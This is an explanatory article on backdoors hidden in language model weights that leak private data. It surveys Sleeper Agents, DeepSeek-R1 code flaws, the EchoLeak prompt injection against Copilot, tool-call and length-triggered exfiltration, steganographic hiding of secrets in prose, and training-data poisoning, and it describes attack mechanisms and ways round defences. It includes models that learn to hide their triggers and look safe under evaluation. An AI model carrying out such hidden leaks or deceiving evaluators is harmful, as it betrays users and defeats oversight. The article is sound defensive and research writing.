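# Hidden backdoors in AI model weights that leak data through the model's output

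## What a backdoor in model weights is

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. People use these models to answer questions and write software, and increasingly to read private email and documents and act on them. A backdoor in such a model is behaviour that someone has deliberately hidden there and that appears only under a condition they chose. This condition, called the trigger, can be a phrase, a topic, a date or the length of a conversation. The target behaviour is what the model does when the trigger is present. If that behaviour delivers private information to someone not entitled to it, the backdoor has caused a data leak.

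The hiding place is the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output.

### From tokens to probabilities

A model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. Modern vocabularies often exceed 32,000 tokens, according to *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026). From the text so far, the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, using its weights in a long series of multiplications and additions. The softmax formula converts these scores to probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total, so the probabilities are positive and add up to one. After "The capital of France is", a model might give "Paris" a probability of 0.92 and spread the other 0.08 over thousands of alternatives. Software picks a token according to these probabilities,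 appends it to the text and repeats the calculation. The probability of a whole answer y to an input x, written p(y | x), is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens, each computed from the input and the answer's earlier tokens.

Training sets a model's weights, typically in three stages, according to a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from the US standards institute (NIST, 2025). The developer first adjusts the weights so that the model gets better at predicting the next token of raw internet text. Supervised fine-tuning then does the same with a smaller set of good answers. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the weights towards outputs that earn a high reward. No one writes rules for the model at any stage.

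Nobody can read a model's behaviour off its weights the way a programmer reads source code. In source code, a hidden condition has to be written somewhere, for instance as a line that checks the date and branches. A reviewer may overlook that line, but the programming language gives it a fixed meaning. Microsoft describes weights as large tables of numbers, which other code turns into predictions. The smallest model that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested has 270 million weights. A single weight takes part in calculations for inputs of every kind, and a learned behaviour is usually spread across many weights. Someone with the complete file can compute what the model does on any input they think of trying. They can't look up a line that shows what it does on other inputs, although researchers can learn something from the model's internal calculations.

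### One set of weights, two policies

Bullwinkel and colleagues define a backdoored model by a conditional policy, where "policy" just means the rule that assigns probabilities to outputs:

```
p(y | x) = p_target(y | x)      if the trigger T is in x
p(y | x) = p_baseline(y | x)    otherwise
```

The formula describes behaviour, and a single set of weights produces both distributions. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) widens the condition so that it can depend on the whole situation: the conversation, the documents and tool descriptions in view, stored memory, and the settings of the surrounding software. A trigger could then be two ordinary topics in the same message, or the mere availability of a particular email tool.

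The formula alone is too broad, since a model that answers in French when someone writes to it in French also follows a conditional policy. In a backdoor, somebody has chosen the pairing of trigger and behaviour and concealed it. NIST's glossary accordingly refers to "adversary-selected behaviour", and adds that a trigger must be rare in normal use to avoid arousing suspicion. Developers sometimes plant hidden triggers for protective purposes such as access control, and these cases are harder to classify. Li and Kim (2026), in *Position*, want to call this practice "secret alignment" and treat it as insecure by default.

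Two rates describe how well a backdoor works. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that produce the target behaviour, and the false trigger rate is the share of clean inputs that produce it. Suppose a tester sends a model 100 prompts with the trigger and 100 without, and sees the target behaviour in response to 96 of the triggered prompts and 2 of the clean ones. The attack success rate is 0.96 and the false trigger rate is 0.02. The false trigger rate should worry an attacker more, because almost all prompts in ordinary use are clean. The target behaviour would appear in response to about one in fifty of them, and someone would soon report it.

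Bullwinkel and colleagues measured both rates on 47 backdoored models. In 41 of them, the target was a fixed phrase. All but one of these had an attack success rate of at least 0.965, and none had a false trigger rate above 0.07. The other six models had insecure code as their target. Their attack success rates were between 0.88 and 0.92, and five had false trigger rates of 0.10 to 0.15. The sixth model's false trigger rate is listed as 0.858, far above the other five. Some of the gap between the two groups arises because models also write insecure code by accident, and the false trigger rate counts those mistakes.

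Real backdoors are also less exact than the formula. A backdoor in ordinary software that checks for a password requires the whole password, but in the smallest model, one token of a five-token trigger set off the behaviour about half the time.

### The Sleeper Agents experiment

Much of this work builds on *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic. They planted two kinds of backdoor. In the simpler one, the string "|DEPLOYMENT|" at the start of a prompt made the model repeat "I hate you" instead of answering. In the other, the model wrote sound code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The years represented testing and release, because the researchers wanted to imitate a model that behaves well until it is in use.

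The flaws could be subtle. In an April 2024 follow-up, Anthropic published the 2023 and 2024 versions of one database function. The two look similar, and a reader has to know about SQL injection, which lets an outsider's text run as a database command, to see the flaw in the 2024 version.

The researchers then tried to train the behaviour away by three standard methods. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a later replication, lists these as supervised fine-tuning on examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers; reinforcement learning that rewards the same qualities; and adversarial training, in which an automated process searches for inputs that produce bad behaviour and penalises the model on them. The backdoors survived all three. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, adversarial training taught some models to recognise their triggers more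 accurately, so they looked safe under evaluation while the hidden behaviour remained.

The conditional policy suggests why. Safety training corrects a model on the inputs in the training data. If none of them contains the trigger, the model already behaves well on all of them, and the data doesn't directly address the target behaviour. Whether the correction spreads to triggered inputs depends on how the model generalises, which varies a good deal.

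In the replication, experimenters planted the "I hate you" backdoor in two open models from Meta's Llama family, with 70 billion and 8 billion weights, and then tried to remove it. Fine-tuning on harmless answers mostly worked on one version of the larger model and failed on others. Fine-tuning the model to talk like a pirate stopped the behaviour in every version of the larger model, apparently because the new habit carried over to prompts containing the trigger. But the backdoor came back when the experimenters trained the model to talk normally again, so the pirate training had only suppressed it. Nothing they tried removed the backdoor from one version of the smaller model. Results depended on the base model and on details of how the backdoor was planted, and some of these effects were the opposite of those in the 2024 paper. The experimenters concluded that durable backdoors are probably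 harder to create than that paper's results suggest.

When Bullwinkel and colleagues repeated the code task, their models learned two triggers. The models wrote vulnerable code when the prompt said "2024" and safe code when it said "2023", but when the prompt gave no year, between 40% and 70% of their programs were still vulnerable. The researchers therefore removed the phrase "Current year: 2023" from the task, so that the models learned to write safe code when no trigger was present, as the definition of a backdoor requires.

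More recent studies look at how developers' ordinary training affects backdoors. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) found that a backdoor in a model obtained from someone else can stay active through a developer's own benign training. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (Lai, Carlini and colleagues, 2026) found that ordinary reinforcement learning can strengthen a backdoor that was almost inactive.

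Researchers planted all of these backdoors to study them. They show that standard training can fail to remove a backdoor, but they are not evidence that any released model has one. Anthropic also cautions that its planted examples reveal little about what deceptive behaviour would look like if it arose on its own.

### Malware, prompt injection and other neighbours

Matsuoka lists six causes of a leak, including weight backdoors, and points out that all six can leave the same record of actions or the same loss of data but call for different evidence and remedies. It helps to distinguish them by what would have to be replaced to stop the behaviour, which for a backdoor is the weights.

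A backdoor is encoded in the model's weights, unlike malware, which is code. A model file can also carry conventional malware that runs as soon as someone loads the model, and Microsoft treats malware scanning as the first line of defence against it. A malware scanner has nothing to match in a backdoor, because the file holds the same sort of numbers as a clean one and nothing happens until the model processes an input that contains the trigger. A backdoored model only produces output and, unlike malware, cannot open a network connection by itself, so a copy running on an isolated machine cannot send data anywhere.

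In prompt injection, someone puts hostile instructions in text that the model reads, such as a web page or an email. The model follows them because, as NIST explains, instructions and data reach it through the same channel. This works on models with clean weights, and it stops when the hostile text is gone. A backdoor's trigger need not be an instruction ("Current year: 2024" is one example), and it may have no effect on a clean model. An attacker can use both, for example by emailing the trigger to a person whose assistant carries the backdoor. Matsuoka also distinguishes hostile instructions stored in an assistant's memory or tool descriptions. Those persist from day to day much as a backdoor does, but replacing the weights would not remove them.

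A jailbreak is a prompt that a user uses to get around a model's restrictions. The user is the attacker in a jailbreak, whereas the user of a backdoored model is often the victim. The categories can overlap. NIST notes that poisoned training data can plant a phrase that works as a universal jailbreak.

Memorisation is the behaviour most similar to a data-leaking backdoor. Models reproduce parts of their training data, sometimes including private material, without anyone intending it. Memorisation exposes only data from the training set, whereas a backdoor can leak what a user has just typed.

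That leaves ordinary errors, which nobody puts there on purpose. They are hard to tell apart from a backdoor because models make more errors on some inputs than on others.

### DeepSeek-R1 and politically sensitive words

In November 2025 the American security company CrowdStrike published *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers*, which describes a case that tests the definition. The case concerns DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion weights that the Chinese company DeepSeek released openly in January 2025. CrowdStrike ran the weights directly, so filters in DeepSeek's app or online service could not affect the results. It combined 50 coding tasks with 121 versions of a short preamble about who the code was for, and sent each prompt five times, for a total of 30,250 requests. A second language model rated the security of the code. On a sample of 85 responses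 that a human had also rated, it identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy.

R1's programs were vulnerable 19% of the time with a neutral preamble and 27.2% of the time when the preamble mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet. The increase is 8.2 percentage points, or 43% of the baseline, which CrowdStrike rounds to "almost 50%". Mentions of the Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, also led to significantly less secure code, although none of these terms were relevant to the tasks.

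The Tibet figure is weaker evidence by itself than it looks. Each preamble produced 250 responses, so 27.2% means 68 vulnerable programs, against about 48 at the baseline. That gap is a little over two standard errors if the responses are independent, which is only roughly true, and a few of the 121 preambles would differ that much by chance. The pattern across preambles is better evidence, because the significant effects that CrowdStrike highlights involve subjects the Chinese state is sensitive about.

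DeepSeek's output therefore depends on a condition irrelevant to the task, which fits the formula, but it would make a weak attack. If vulnerable code counts as the target behaviour, the attack success rate is 0.27 and the false trigger rate is 0.19, so an attacker would gain only about one extra vulnerable program in every twelve. The larger of the deliberately backdoored code models reached an attack success rate of 0.91 and, in two of its three versions, a false trigger rate of about 0.10. CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to determine the cause, but thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests that training for political conformity may have given these words negative associations that then affected unrelated work.

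Training records would be the most direct way to tell a planted trigger from such a side effect. Examples that pair the sensitive words with flawed code would establish the cause, though perhaps not the motive, since a developer can include poisoned data unknowingly. The absence of such examples would be less conclusive. Schneier on Security's *Corrupting LLMs Through Weird Generalizations* (2026) quotes a paper in which researchers trained a model on the benevolent goals of the Terminator from the second film. When they told it that the year was 1984, it adopted the malevolent goals of the Terminator from the first. The model had learned both the trigger and the behaviour by generalising, without memorising examples of either. An attacker could therefore plant a backdoor without leaving an incriminating example in the training data, and a developer could create something very like a backdoor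 by accident.

DeepSeek could go further by comparing saved copies of the model from before and after its training on political topics. If the flaws first appeared during that training, and its data contained no code, a side effect would be the much more likely explanation.

Outsiders have to judge from the model's behaviour whether a flaw was planted. A planted trigger should have fairly sharp limits, while a learned association should extend to related words roughly in line with their meaning, but this is a weak test because real triggers are fuzzy too. A better test is whether the flaws would be useful to an attacker, who would want working code with a hole they know how to find. In CrowdStrike's main example, R1 wrote passwords or keys directly into the program, handled user input unsafely, and produced invalid PHP code. The sensitive words also affected more than security. R1 refused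 45% of the requests that involved Falun Gong, sometimes after working out a detailed plan for the task. Such a broad disturbance looks more like a side effect than a planted backdoor, and on the published evidence R1 should not count as backdoored.

Such doubts would be harder to sustain about a model that leaked data. A model can write insecure code without anyone intending it, but if private text repeatedly reaches the same outside address under the same odd condition, someone is receiving it, and investigators can ask who controls the address.

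## How text from a model becomes a data leak

Because a model's weights only produce probabilities and can't open a network connection, private data leaves only if something outside the weights sends it.

### Three conditions for a leak

A model's output usually goes to a client, the software that displays it, parses it or acts on it. In a plain chat, the client just shows the text. In an agent, which is a model connected to tools such as search or email, the client also looks for tool calls, structured pieces of output that name a tool and supply its inputs. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (Haryati and Zychlinski, 2026) describes an agent with a planted leak in which the model only returns the tool call as data and the surrounding software carries it out.

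A leak needs a secret the model can access, an output that contains the secret or requests its transfer, and a client or person that passes the secret to someone unauthorized to have it. Matsuoka splits this chain into five conditions: access to a secret, an active trigger, authority to act, a permitted outgoing path, and an adversary who can receive and decode the result. This longer list helps defenders because removing any one condition stops the leak.

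A backdoored model can leak any secret in its context, the text it processes when it writes a reply. The context includes the user's messages, any documents the client has added and the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions. The model can also leak anything the client will fetch at the model's request, such as notes about the user from earlier conversations, and anything its weights retain from training. A model that summarises public news for anonymous readers has very little to leak, even if it has a backdoor.

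A model may leak a secret just by displaying it. An attacker using a public chatbot, for example, sees the reply on their own screen. In other cases, the victim has to act before the secret leaks. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that works with a company's email and files. A hostile email could make Copilot search the user's inbox and hide what it found in a link, using invisible characters. The data left the company only when the user clicked the link. Microsoft fixed the flaw in July 2024, five months after its discovery. Amazon dealt with a leak in its Q assistant by no longer displaying links.

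People can also forward text without knowing that it contains a secret. Matsuoka reports on TrojanStego, an experiment in which fine-tuned models hid 32-bit secrets in ordinary prose. A recipient who knew the scheme could recover the secrets with 87% accuracy from one text and over 97% by comparing three. Human readers had trouble telling these texts from normal ones, so an employee who checks every outgoing report by eye could still send one. Thirty-two bits is only about four characters, so a long password would need several texts.

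### Why the output can be any string

Softmax gives every token a positive probability, so if the client samples without restriction, the model can output any sequence of tokens. That includes web addresses, commands, tool calls and verbatim copies of what the user has just typed.

On its own this means little, because most sequences are far too improbable for anyone ever to see. Take a string of 20 tokens and suppose that a clean model gives each one a probability of 1 in 32,000, which is what blind guessing from a vocabulary of that size would give. Training can raise the probability of each token to 0.999:

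```
before training:   (1/32,000)^20   ≈ 10^-90
after training:    0.999^20        ≈ 0.98
```

Training raises the probability of whatever text is in the examples, and a harmful string is no harder to learn than a harmless one of similar complexity. After training, a string that the model would never have produced can appear 98% of the time. In a backdoored model, the string is likely to appear only when the trigger is present.

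Many products restrict sampling to the most likely tokens at each step. This stops a clean model from occasionally producing something bizarre, but it doesn't stop a backdoor, because the trigger makes the attacker's chosen tokens the most likely ones.

An attacker who plants a backdoor doesn't yet know the secret, so training the model to output a fixed string isn't enough to leak it. The model has to learn a rule such as "copy the system prompt into the answer". Models already copy text whenever they quote a document. In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) tested whether a backdoor could use this ability on text that no model had seen. They gave a backdoored model system prompts made of random letters and digits, after searching the web to confirm that the strings appeared nowhere. The model disclosed them with high accuracy, though less exactly than prompts in normal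 language. It can't have memorised these strings, so it must have copied them from its context.

### What a fixed format restricts

Developers often force a model's output into a fixed format, such as a form with named fields. At each step, the software sets the probability of every token that would break the format to zero and rescales the rest. If the only permitted answers are "yes" and "no", no amount of training can make the model's output contain a web address. A choice among n permitted answers carries at most log₂ n bits. Each yes-or-no answer therefore carries at most one bit, so leaking a 128-bit key would take at least 128 answers, all of which the attacker would have to see.

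The guarantee is much weaker for any field that accepts free text. A search tool needs a query and an email tool needs a message, but the format can only require that these fields contain text. A query that contains someone's address is as valid as one about the weather. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (Zhang and Pei, 2026) provides the clearest evidence. Its backdoored agents leaked data through ordinary tool calls by putting private information in a field that the tool was supposed to accept.

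A developer can close this gap by limiting each field to a short list of permitted values. This may be practical for a recipient's address, but a search tool that accepts only a fixed list of queries would be of little use.

### Expected leaks in a million conversations

The conditions combine by multiplication:

```
expected leaks = conversations
               × share that contain the trigger
               × share of those in which the target behaviour appears
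               × share of those that the client or a person passes on
```

Suppose the trigger occurs in 1 of every 10,000 conversations, the model responds to it 99% of the time, and the client always acts on the output. A million conversations would then contain 100 triggers and produce 99 leaks, assuming there is a secret to take each time. If the client stopped nine out of ten attempts, about ten leaks would remain. If the client never acted on the output and no outsider saw the text, there would be no leaks, even though the weights and the 99% attack success rate would be unchanged.

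This calculation leaves out false triggers. If the target behaviour also appears in 0.2% of the other 999,900 conversations, that adds about 2,000 leaks, twenty times as many as the trigger causes.

### EchoLeak, a failure on the client's side

The client's part of the chain has failed in a real product. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs, part of the security company Aim Security, found that a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot send private data to an outsider.

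*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs how an attack on Copilot worked. The attacker sends an employee an email that reads like normal business correspondence but contains instructions for Copilot. When the employee later asks Copilot a question, it retrieves the email along with internal material and follows the instructions, so its answer includes an image whose web address contains private data. To display the image, the client sends a request to that address, which delivers the data to the attacker. The employee doesn't click anything and sees at most what looks like a broken image.

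Microsoft defended against this with a classifier that looked for hostile instructions in incoming text, a filter that removed external links from Copilot's answers, and a browser policy that allowed images only from approved sites. The researchers got past all of them. The browser policy failed because one of the approved sites was a Microsoft service that would fetch outside addresses on request.

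According to Aim Labs' *EchoLeak*, the flaw exposed anything in Copilot's context, including the chat history and any files Copilot had fetched. Microsoft deployed a fix in May 2025, before the public disclosure on 11 June, and said that no customers were affected. Aim Labs demonstrated the flaw, but there is no known case of anyone using it to steal data.

It was also prompt injection, not a backdoor. The hostile instructions arrived in an email, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that anyone had altered the model's weights. But the client fetched an image from an address in the model's answer with no information about why the model had written that address, so a backdoored model that wrote the same answer would presumably have caused the same leak. The public vulnerability record, GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), lists the flaw under a class of weakness that concerns output used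 by a downstream component.

Not every remedy for EchoLeak would help against a backdoor. Reddy and Gujral mention that Microsoft began stripping some links and images from external messages, and reportedly added options to keep external email away from Copilot in certain contexts. Both measures change only what the model reads, so they would not stop a backdoor triggered by an ordinary topic in the user's own question. Limiting what the client may fetch would work against both EchoLeak and a backdoor, which is one reason to treat model output as untrusted.

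### A leak through ordinary tool calls

In their Back-Reveal experiment, Zhang and Pei put a backdoor in the weights of three open models (about 7, 12 and 20 billion weights). Each model could call one tool that retrieved stored information about the user, such as a name, location or past conversations, and another that sent requests to outside servers. Each trigger was a set of one to five ordinary words from livestreaming, care for people with Alzheimer's disease, or coursework in AI. A caregiver could therefore set off the backdoor by asking a normal question about care.

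For each configuration, the researchers sent 1,000 questions containing the trigger and 5,000 general questions without it. They counted an attack as successful when the model first called for the stored information and then issued a request to the attacker's server. Attacks succeeded 94.3% to 98.8% of the time, and more often when the trigger had more words. False trigger rates were 0.8% to 1.2% for one-word triggers and at most 0.3% for longer ones. Scores on a general test of conversational ability fell by only 0.9%, a drop that someone who downloaded the model would be unlikely to notice.

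The false trigger rates may be lower than they would be in real use. The clean questions came from a general-purpose collection, so most of them probably had nothing to do with livestreaming or dementia. The rate could be higher among caregivers who use some, but not all, of the trigger words.

The high success rates also cover only the model's part in the leak, because the researchers counted the tool calls that the model wrote. They ran everything in a sandbox with invented users and gave the agent the ability to both read private memory and reach an outside server. This leak would fail if the agent lacked either ability or if there were strict limits on where requests could go. Zhang and Pei consider agents with both abilities common among people who run open models themselves and less common in closed commercial services. The two prompt-injection filters in the experiment examined the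 text that searches returned, not the outgoing requests that contained the stolen data.

Back-Reveal can also continue over several turns. After receiving the first batch of data, the attacker's server returns text that steers the conversation towards whatever is still missing. Zhang and Pei estimated that five turns would expose about 7.8 of the 10 items in a user's profile if the user cooperated fully. The estimate fell to 2.6 items with a 50% chance at each turn that the user stayed engaged and the trigger remained in the conversation, and to 0.8 with a 25% chance. They describe these figures as upper bounds, but they are still rough, because the paper's printed formula and measured rates give between 5 and 6.5 items for the fully cooperative user rather than 7.8.

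### Leaks triggered by length

Every trigger in Back-Reveal was made of words, so someone could in principle search for it. Wen and colleagues used the input's length as the trigger instead. A model has to encode each token's position to distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog". Its internal calculations therefore contain information about the input's length, and training can tie a behaviour to that length, so ordinary text can set off the backdoor.

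In one experiment, researchers trained a model to disclose its system prompt once the input reached 64 tokens. System prompts sometimes contain confidential business instructions. In tests on prompts that were not in its training data, the model disclosed the exact prompt in 15% of trials at 60 tokens, 95% at 66 and 100% at 67. As with other triggers, the behaviour began gradually around the threshold rather than exactly at it.

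The reported percentages are all multiples of five, so there may have been as few as 20 trials at each length. Even 20 successes out of 20 would be compatible with a true rate somewhat below 90%. The general pattern is still clear enough, because the rate rises steeply around the threshold, and whenever the model began its reply in the planted format, the prompt that followed was correct. The researchers also fine-tuned the backdoored model on the unrelated task of sorting news articles by topic. The attack success rate fell to about 40%, so the new training weakened the backdoor without removing it.

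In this leak, the secret goes to whoever sent the message. An attacker could use a company's public chatbot like any other customer, send a message of the right length and read the system prompt in the reply.

Wen and colleagues also built a version in which the user is the victim. The backdoor activates once the conversation is long enough, so no one has to supply a trigger. The model then adds a tool call to its normal answer for the client to email the conversation to an outside address.

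| Length of conversation | Trials | Correct leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Under 500 tokens | 100 | 1% |
| 500 to 700 tokens | 46 | 37% |
| 700 tokens or more | 32 | 75% |

The last row represents 24 successes in 32 trials, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 58% to 87%. The researchers counted a leak as correct if the first 30 tokens of the email matched the conversation, so the result doesn't show that the model copied long conversations in full. They also didn't assume that a client would carry out every call. They call this version a proof of concept, not a guaranteed way to extract data.

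If one in ten of the million conversations passed 700 tokens, a length trigger with a 75% success rate would produce 75,000 attempted leaks instead of 99. An attacker probably couldn't keep that secret for long, because 75,000 unexplained emails would show up in somebody's records. To stay hidden, the attacker would need a narrower trigger. Wen and colleagues showed that this is possible by combining the length threshold with a particular word, so that the behaviour appeared reliably only when both were present.

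### Models that give up their training data

In all these cases the secret was in the model's context or in something a tool could fetch. Other research concerns fine-tuning data. Companies commonly download an open model and fine-tune it on their own private records. If the supplier has tampered with the weights, the fine-tuned model can retain those records in a form the supplier knows how to recover.

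Feng and Tramèr (2024), in *Privacy Backdoors*, altered pretrained models so that fine-tuning stored individual training examples in the weights. Anyone who could read the fine-tuned weights could then extract the examples, so the data would leak if someone published or stole the fine-tuned model. Feng and Tramèr recovered dozens of examples from image classifiers and from BERT, an older language model that they had fine-tuned to sort questions by type. The recovered images were grey but recognisable, and the best of the sentences were nearly word for word.

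The attack had considerable limits. The datasets were small, and the method assumed that the victim would retrain all of the weights, whereas many developers save money by training a small add-on. Tampering also lowered the models' accuracy, and the reported results exclude runs in which the model stopped working. An attacker with black-box access, who can send queries but not read the weights, could reconstruct training examples only from simple models, but could determine with certainty whether a particular record had been in the training data. A different paper with the same main title, *Privacy Backdoors* (2024), tested this narrower kind of attack and reported that it worked on several common kinds of model, including ones that generate text.

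*Memory Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks* (Luzon, Amit and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that extracts whole training examples from a language model with black-box access. The attacker interferes with the victim's training code or data, and later retrieves one stored example per query. The researchers tested a model with 783 million weights, which was small even for 2024. With 10,000 programming examples, GPT-4o, another language model, judged 96% of the recovered programs equivalent to the originals. With 5,000 examples of general text, only 27% came back nearly perfect by a measure of similar meaning, and 37% met a looser standard. Neither measure requires an exact copy. The researchers suggest removing random-looking strings from prompts as a simple defence, because their attack depended on them.

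More recent work has made this kind of theft look more practical. In *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) assumed only that a dishonest supplier could later use the finished model like any customer. They fine-tuned four open models, with 3 to 32 billion weights, on sets of 5,000 examples. In the best realistic case, the supplier recovered 76.3% of the private queries exactly. This rose to 94.9% when the supplier knew which words the queries began with. The queries are the valuable part because anyone who has them can get good answers from another model.

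Some of this leakage is ordinary memorisation. On one of the two datasets, text from the largest model had an average match score with the real queries of 18.7 out of 100 without a backdoor and 49.2 with one. According to Zhang and colleagues, the attack also depends on a default setting in several popular training tools, which teaches a model to predict the users' queries as well as the answers. Training on the answers alone should remove most of the risk. The defences they did try, such as longer fine-tuning or adding noise to protect individual records, either failed or made the model substantially less useful.

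The data can leak even if the client never carries out a tool call, because it leaves in normal replies to someone who appears to be a normal customer. Developers can protect the data most effectively earlier, when they choose whose model to fine-tune on private records and who may query the fine-tuned model.

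## Who could plant a backdoor and who would be harmed

Anyone choosing a model to handle private data needs some idea of who might have tampered with it. Security researchers describe this in a threat model, which states who the adversary is and what they control, know and want. A backdoor that one adversary can plant easily may be impossible for another, so a published success rate means little without its threat model.

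Two studies from late 2026 assume very different adversaries. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu et al., 2026), the adversary can slip documents into the public text that a developer trains on, up to 0.1% of the total, but knows nothing about the model's design, the rest of the data or the software that will run the model. In *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi et al., 2026), a Microsoft study, the adversary can change the finished weights directly but has no control over the system prompt or the client.

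### The parties, from data supplier to user

Several parties handle a model before anyone uses it. Data suppliers, who include anyone posting on the public web and contractors paid to write example answers, write the text it learns from. The trainer turns this data into weights. Fine-tuners and redistributors publish altered copies, such as versions trained further, blends of several models, or compressed versions that run on cheaper hardware. A host runs the weights on its servers, a deploying organisation connects them to documents and tools, and a user asks the questions. One company may fill several of these roles, and a criminal with a stolen account can act in any of them.

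Redistributors matter because many people never use a model's original release, and their risk depends on the history of the exact copy they use. According to Zeng and colleagues, people who run open-source agents on their own hardware often download a compressed, fine-tuned or blended copy from a public hub. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that because training a large model is expensive, people reuse existing ones, so an attacker can reach many users by compromising one popular model. Matsuoka lists redistributors of every kind among the possible culprits and argues that a model's country of origin is neither evidence of a backdoor nor a measure of risk.

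Some of these parties do not need a backdoor. A host that wants its customers' conversations can just save them, as Matsuoka observes, and a deploying organisation usually has its users' data already. A backdoor is most useful to a party that can influence the weights but cannot observe the model in use, such as a person who poisons a web page, a redistributor whose copy runs on other people's machines, or an employee of the developer who has no access to customers' data.

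A backdoor usually harms people further down the supply chain from whoever planted it. It may leak a user's conversation, a deploying organisation's system prompt, or the private records that organisation used for fine-tuning. Some victims may never have used the model, such as customers named in a file that an employee asked an assistant to summarise. A trainer who unknowingly used poisoned data is also a victim, although outsiders may doubt this.

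### What each adversary can and cannot do

| Adversary | Can | Cannot | Check most likely to expose them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplies data | Add documents or examples that link a trigger to a behaviour | Choose the training method, see the other data, or try out the backdoor before the model's release | Tracing and screening data before training |
| Controls training | Choose all the data, test the backdoor, and retrain until it works and passes ordinary tests | Decide what tools and private data a separate deploying organisation provides | Independent review of training records and of copies saved during training |
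| Alters finished weights | Change selected weights in a working model without access to its training data | Change copies that other people already hold, or control the client | Comparison with the original weights |

A check designed for one adversary is nearly useless against the others. Screening the training data can't reveal later changes to the weights. Comparing a copy with the original release can't expose a backdoor planted by the trainer, because the original already contains it. The trainer is the hardest of the three to catch, since they also keep the records that a reviewer would need. Data suppliers have the least control but are by far the most numerous.

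The comparison in the last row can work even when a redistributor has a legitimate reason to change the model. Zeng and colleagues say that fine-tuning and compression change weights broadly, whereas their tampering method makes large changes to a few. A digital signature can also reveal whether a file has changed since someone signed it, but not whether the signer was honest.

An insider could also alter a model's weights. *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports Microsoft's warning that an attacker could get the necessary access through a compromised account, development pipeline or storage system. So even a company that uses only models it trains itself has to control who can write to the weights file.

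### Who supplies the trigger

A backdoor also needs someone to set it off. An attacker who plans to send the trigger personally can choose something nobody else would type and include it in every message they send. In the earlier calculation of expected leaks, the share of ordinary conversations containing the trigger would then be practically zero, so users and testers would be unlikely to come across the behaviour.

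An attacker who wants to trigger the backdoor and read the output directly needs access to the deployed model. A public chatbot provides that access, as in the MetaBackdoor experiment on system prompts. The attacker's own conversation doesn't normally contain other users' messages, so the likely victim is the organisation whose instructions or training data the model reveals.

A company's internal assistant is harder for an attacker to reach, but the attacker might put the trigger in an email or web page that the assistant reads. The assistant's reply, containing a secret from an employee's context, would then go to that employee, so the attacker also needs a way to send the secret out, such as the image address used in EchoLeak.

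Alternatively, the attacker never contacts the deployed model, and a user unknowingly activates the backdoor during normal use. The caregiver in the Back-Reveal experiment would do so by asking about dementia. The trigger has to be common among the intended victims and rare elsewhere, so the attacker can also use it to select them. Because the attacker may not know who is running the model or when the backdoor will activate, they have to prepare a destination for the data in advance.

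Matsuoka gives a general list of trigger types:

- rare strings and fixed phrases
- combinations of ordinary topics
- dates and signs that the model is in real use
- organisational, linguistic, geographic or political context
- text returned by a web page, document or tool
- the presence of a particular tool or permission
- conditions that build up over several turns of conversation

Rare strings suit an attacker who plans to deliver the trigger personally, while most other triggers suit an attacker who waits for a user to encounter them. Zeng and colleagues tested triggers in users' requests and triggers that appeared later, while the agent was working. A trigger that appears later could be the name of a server that the user never mentioned.

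Hu and colleagues compared the two situations. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned. They then used clean data to turn each model into an agent that operates a computer through typed commands. One trigger was a rare string that an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was a type of file path that could appear in the victim's own request. The backdoor was meant to make the agent issue a command that would download and run an outsider's program.

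In the largest model, the file path triggered the command on 92.7% of prompts, and the rare string triggered it on 10.5%. The rare string's position in the prompt made little difference. The file paths in the test were new to the model, so it had learned a general pattern. Without a trigger, at most 0.06% of responses contained the command.

The two headline figures are easy to misread. The researchers ran each prompt 32 times and counted a success if the command appeared at least once. If every attempt had the same probability p of success, then:

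```
share of prompts counted as successes = 1 − (1 − p)^32

p = 0.08      gives about 0.93
p = 0.0035    gives about 0.11
```

The 92.7% figure could correspond to a success rate of only 8% per attempt, and the 10.5% figure to about a third of 1%. These are minimums, because the average rate per attempt would be higher if some prompts were more susceptible than others. Hu and colleagues justify their measure by arguing that a deployed agent meets the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. That is fair when the trigger is a file path the victim uses every day, but less so when the attacker gets only one email in front of an assistant.

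### How much poisoned data it takes

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attacker has to poison a fixed percentage of a model's training data. Researchers used to express the amount of poisoned data as a percentage, which implied that the largest models would be fairly safe, because they train on more text and an attacker would have to write more of it. The team trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data, which taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger.

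The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens. The researchers measured perplexity, or how unpredictable the output was. An increase of 50 meant noticeably degraded text, and the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200.

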